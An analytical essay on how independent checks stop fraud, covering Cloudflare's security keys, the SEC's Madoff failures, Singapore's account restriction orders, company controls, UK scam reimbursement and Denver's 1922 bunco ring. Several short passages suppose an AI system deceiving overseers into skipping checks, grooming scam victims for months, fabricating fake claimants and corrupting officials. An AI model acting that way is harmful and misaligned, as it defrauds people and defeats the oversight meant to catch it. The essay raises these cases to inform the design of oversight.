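On 20 July 2022, within one minute, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages with a link to what looked like the company's login page. The attackers had registered the page's address, cloudflare-okta.com, less than 40 minutes earlier, so Cloudflare's monitoring hadn't detected it yet. According to Cloudflare (2022), three employees entered their usernames and passwords.

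The fake page sent these to the attackers at once, and could also prompt for the one-time code that many companies use as a second check. An attacker can enter the code on the real site before it expires, so it doesn't protect someone fooled by the page. Cloudflare's employees instead used security keys, small devices that hold a separate secret for each website. The browser gives the key the page's true address, so on a fake site the key produces nothing the real site would accept, even if the employee is convinced the site is real. The attackers tried the stolen passwords on the real site and couldn't get in.

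Three out of 76 is about 4%. At that rate, an attacker who messages 76 people has about a 95% chance of fooling at least one of them. Training that halved the rate would lower that chance only to about 78%. The attackers fooled three people but still failed because of the security keys.

Google reported similar results on a larger scale, telling KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that none of its more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on their work accounts since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys. Both companies were reporting on themselves, and Cloudflare sells related security products. But attackers did break into another company, Twilio, around the time of the attack on Cloudflare, using a very similar method.

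A better attacker would target something other than the login. Cloudflare's attackers had also prepared a download that would have let them control an employee's computer remotely, although the attack didn't get that far. Account recovery is another target. Companies need some way to let in people who have lost their keys, and if a help-desk worker can do that over the phone, the attacker has to fool only that worker. An attacker could also persuade an employee who has logged in properly to send a file or make a payment, since a key verifies who has logged in but can't detect whether someone is deceiving them.

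British banks use a weaker independent check called Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. This can expose a fraudster who claims that an account belongs to the victim's builder, but the payer can ignore the result. The check also fails if the scammer gives the account holder's real name and a reason for paying that person. Some scammers have the victim first move money to another account in the victim's own name, perhaps at a cryptocurrency exchange, so the names match. Norfleet's check on the wallet had the same weakness.

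### The trades nobody checked

Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York broker, ran a Ponzi scheme, which uses new investors' money to pay earlier ones and reports profits that don't exist. Harry Markopolos, a Boston financial analyst, told Congress that it took him four hours to work out that Madoff was a fraud. The Washington Times (2009) reported that he then spent nearly a decade trying to get the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to investigate.

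The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, later reviewed what had gone wrong and counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and Madoff's confession in December 2008 (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). The SEC received three versions of Markopolos's complaint, in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, such as impossibly steady returns and an unrealistic volume of options trading.

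SEC staff could have caught Madoff without following this analysis. If he had really been trading, independent organisations would have had records of it. The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations related to his investment business, but never used such records to check his trades.

The SEC came close to checking Madoff's trades with outside parties several times. In 1992, staff wanted records held by the Depository Trust Company, an independent clearing agency, but got them from Madoff instead. In one of two examinations in 2004 and 2005, staff drafted a letter asking an industry body for trading data but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In the other, an assistant director asked a firm that Madoff said he used to clear his trades. The firm replied that his account had shown no activity in the period, and the assistant director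 did not follow up. ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades* recounts that Madoff gave investigators his account number at the clearing agency in 2006 and thought they would expose him the following Monday, but nobody called the agency.

These officials caught Madoff in contradictions, asked him about them, and accepted implausible answers. A routine request to the clearing agency would have worked better, even if the person sending it had trusted Madoff completely. But the SEC left the request to the judgment of people who were dealing with Madoff, and they never thought it worth the trouble. An optimizer facing an independent check would therefore have good reason to discourage people from using it, by seeming reliable or by making the check seem slow and unnecessary.

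A judge in an AI debate could repeat the mistake of 1992 by asking a debater for a copy of the document it is quoting. The judge would do better to get the document directly from wherever it is kept.

### Delaying people who still believe

An independent check helps only if the victim accepts the result. Victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. Scammers usually persuaded people to send money rather than taking control of their accounts.

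Since July 2025, a law has let Singapore's police restrict the bank account of someone they think is about to pay a scammer, even if that person objects. Police can issue a restriction order only as a last resort. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that an order lasts 30 days and that police can renew it up to five times. The minister who introduced the law cited a 64-year-old woman who had lost S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

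Police have rarely used this power. They had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). Nine were still in force, two had ended after reaching the maximum number of extensions, and police had lifted one because they judged the person no longer at risk. Ten of the 12 people asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and police approved the requests.

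Twelve orders are too few to explain why reported scams in Singapore fell from more than 50,000 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, or to show how often a delay frees someone from a scammer's influence. But an order does keep the money in the account for a while, which no warning can guarantee.

With a limit of five extensions, the six 30-day periods end after 180 days, so a scammer knows how long to wait. Romance-baiting scams already take weeks or months. A human operator might move on to an easier victim, but an AI system could send affectionate messages every day for six months at almost no cost. It could also coach the victim to request withdrawals for rent or medical bills, and the officer who approves them would then have to spot the trick.

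### Approvals and tip-offs inside companies

Companies can't investigate every employee who might be lying, so they limit what each one can do alone. Under separation of duties, one person might add a supplier to the payment system, another approve the supplier's invoices, and a third release the money. An employee who invents a supplier then has to recruit or fool at least one colleague.

The best-known figures on company fraud come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), whose members submit cases they have investigated. *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone, $125,000 with two people, and $324,000 with three or more. This may be because people working together can get around controls that would stop one person acting alone. But larger frauds may simply need more people, and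 separation of duties wasn't among the 18 controls whose effects ACFE measured.

It did measure several related controls:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
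| Hotline for reporting fraud | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |
| External audit of accounts | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 15 months |

Compulsory holidays can expose fraud even if nobody suspects the person who is away. Somebody else has to do the job for a week or two, and may find entries that only the fraudster could explain.

Organisations with these controls may differ in other ways, such as being better run, so the table can't show how much effect each control has. It also leaves out undiscovered frauds.

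Tip-offs exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the rest from customers and suppliers. External audits exposed at most 3%, although 83% of the organisations had them. A fraudster can prepare for an auditor much more easily than for every colleague, customer and supplier who might notice something.

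ACFE also says that fraud training more than doubles the chance that an employee will give a useful tip, because 71% of the employees who gave one worked at organisations that provided training. But 67% of all organisations in the study provided training, so the 71% would have been about 67% if training had made no difference.

Owners and executives are often the weak point. Managers or others had overridden existing controls in 19% of the cases. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for those by other employees, and lasted almost three times as long.

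An outside optimizer could try to fool all the approvers with the same story. Suppose each of two approvers has a 10% chance of accepting a false invoice. If they judge it independently, there is a 1% chance that both accept it. If the second approver accepts whatever the first one signed, or both rely on the same forged supplier email, that chance is still about 10%. Fraudsters already exploit this through business email compromise, posing as a supplier or senior executive to divert a payment. Singapore recorded 262 such cases in the first half of 2026, with an average loss of about S$219,000.

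The same problem would arise if several people, or several copies of one AI model, reviewed a proposal using only the evidence its author had supplied. Giving them different sources would help more than adding another reviewer.

### Making banks pay

Banks can see patterns in payments that a customer can't, but they have little financial reason to prevent a scam if the customer bears the loss. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank pays half. The bank that received the money, which is in a good position to notice an account that a fraudster is using, pays the other half.

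The country's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned a study of the scheme's first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that losses to these scams were about 21% (£73 million a year) lower than in 2023. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, so the estimated net benefit was £17 million to £29 million a year.

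The scheme covered every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that it caused the fall is that the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by no more than 23%. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway. But many firms told the researchers that the scheme had led them to strengthen their controls or do so sooner.

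Figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, seem to contradict this. They show that losses from scams in which the victim sends the money rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million (Payment Expert, 2026). Part of the difference is that UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. Many investment scams in the 2025 figures probably took place before the scheme began, because victims often take more than a year to report them.

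That delay also weakens the evaluation. To compare the two periods fairly, it counted only scams that victims reported within six months. UK Finance (2026) objects that this gives an incomplete picture, particularly of investment and romance scams. The scheme has apparently reduced scams that people discover quickly, but its effect on long cons is still unknown.

Reimbursement is working well for the payments the scheme covers. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), victims got back £316 million by the end of March 2026, 88% of the money lost in eligible claims. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless. So far there is no sign that people are taking more risks now that banks have to cover their losses, although some critics had expected this. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew that the scheme existed.

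The amount paid back in the first three months of 2026, £72.6 million, was the highest since the scheme began. Scams may be increasing again, or people may only now be reporting older ones.

The scheme can also be defrauded by someone who invents a convincing victim and claims money for a scam that never happened. Confirmed cases make up only 0.5% of claims by value, though some firms suspect there are more. For an AI system that could produce thousands of plausible victims with matching message histories, this might be easier than fooling real ones. Banks would then have to judge which claimants are lying, and the scheme was supposed to make that kind of judgment less important.

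### Where fraud goes next

When one route closes, fraudsters may give up or switch to another that is still open. Losses in Britain and Singapore show signs of both. The British figures compare 2023 with 2025, and the Singaporean figures compare the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2026.

| Type of loss | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| UK, international transfers | £21 million | £60 million |
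| UK, transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges | £59 million | £153 million |
| Singapore, cryptocurrency | S$114.9 million | S$65.5 million |
| Singapore, impersonation of officials | S$132.9 million | S$90.8 million |
| Singapore, business email compromise | S$19.5 million | S$57.3 million |
| Singapore, all scams | S$500.2 million | S$410.6 million |

The British reimbursement scheme doesn't cover international transfers. Losses from these were fairly stable until 2023, then rose by £39 million, about half the estimated fall in losses from domestic scams. Even if the scheme caused the whole increase, only part of the domestic fraud would have moved to international transfers. The comparison is rough because the two figures are based on different ways of dating scams.

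The rise in cryptocurrency losses is harder to interpret. It began in 2023, well before the scheme, and probably reflects the general growth of cryptocurrency. Many of these payments also appear in the domestic figures that Frontier Economics used, so subtracting them from the benefit would count them twice. Most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed thought fraudsters were changing tactics in response to the scheme.

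In Singapore, some scammers have stopped using banks to move the money. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports at least 131 cases in 2025 of victims buying gold bars and handing them over, because gold is harder for the authorities to track. Police also report that scammers posing as officials still collect cash and valuables in person. But a gang has to send someone to collect the gold, which is riskier and slower than a bank transfer. Total losses fell by nearly S$90 million even though losses from business email compromise almost tripled.

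Closing a route can therefore reduce fraud even if some of it moves to other routes, because those often cost the fraudster more. A stronger optimizer would probably reduce this benefit. A gang may need months to learn that banks are stopping domestic payments but allowing transfers abroad. A system running thousands of conversations could try every route in a day and direct the next victim to whichever one worked.

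### Denver, 1922

All these defences fail if the people who run them work for the fraudster. In the early 1920s, Lou Blonger's gang ran big-store swindles on rich tourists in Denver. Police and judges took bribes to ignore the swindles, according to Westword's *Phil Van Cise*, and confidence men called the whole city the Big Store. Victims who went to the police were reporting the crime to a force that the gang was bribing.

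Philip Van Cise, who became district attorney in 1921, kept his investigation away from the police. Wealthy citizens secretly paid for it, and he hired former federal agents and other outsiders. The Denver Public Library's *Photo Archive Friday* describes how the investigators hid a microphone in the room where the gang worked, tapped its telephones, and watched through telescopes. This let them gather evidence without relying on victims to complain.

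Van Cise also needed to arrest the gang without warning it. On 24 and 25 August, he used 18 state rangers instead of the city police, according to the Denver Post report *34 Held in Roundup of 'Bunco' Men* (Parkhill, 1922). The rangers arrested 34 men, and Van Cise held them in the basement of his own church because someone at the city jail might have tipped off the rest of the gang. *Trial Chronology* reports that a few days later, a prosecutor's letter asking for the arrest of A. W. Duff, one of the gang's alleged lieutenants, turned up in Duff's own desk.

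The city government did little to help. The mayor called Van Cise extravagant and criticised the citizens who had assisted him. Van Cise asked the council for $30,000 to fund the prosecution and got $15,000. Several of the men escaped by jumping bail, but a court convicted 20, including Blonger.

Norfleet said he had helped to break up this ring, but a victim's persistence would have achieved little if Blonger had been bribing every official. The gang had bought protection only within the city, so Van Cise could use state rangers and private money that the council didn't control. Private funding was also risky, since donors could have paid a prosecutor to leave someone alone. An optimizer able to influence officials at every level, or the people who choose them, would have left Van Cise with no independent officials to help him.
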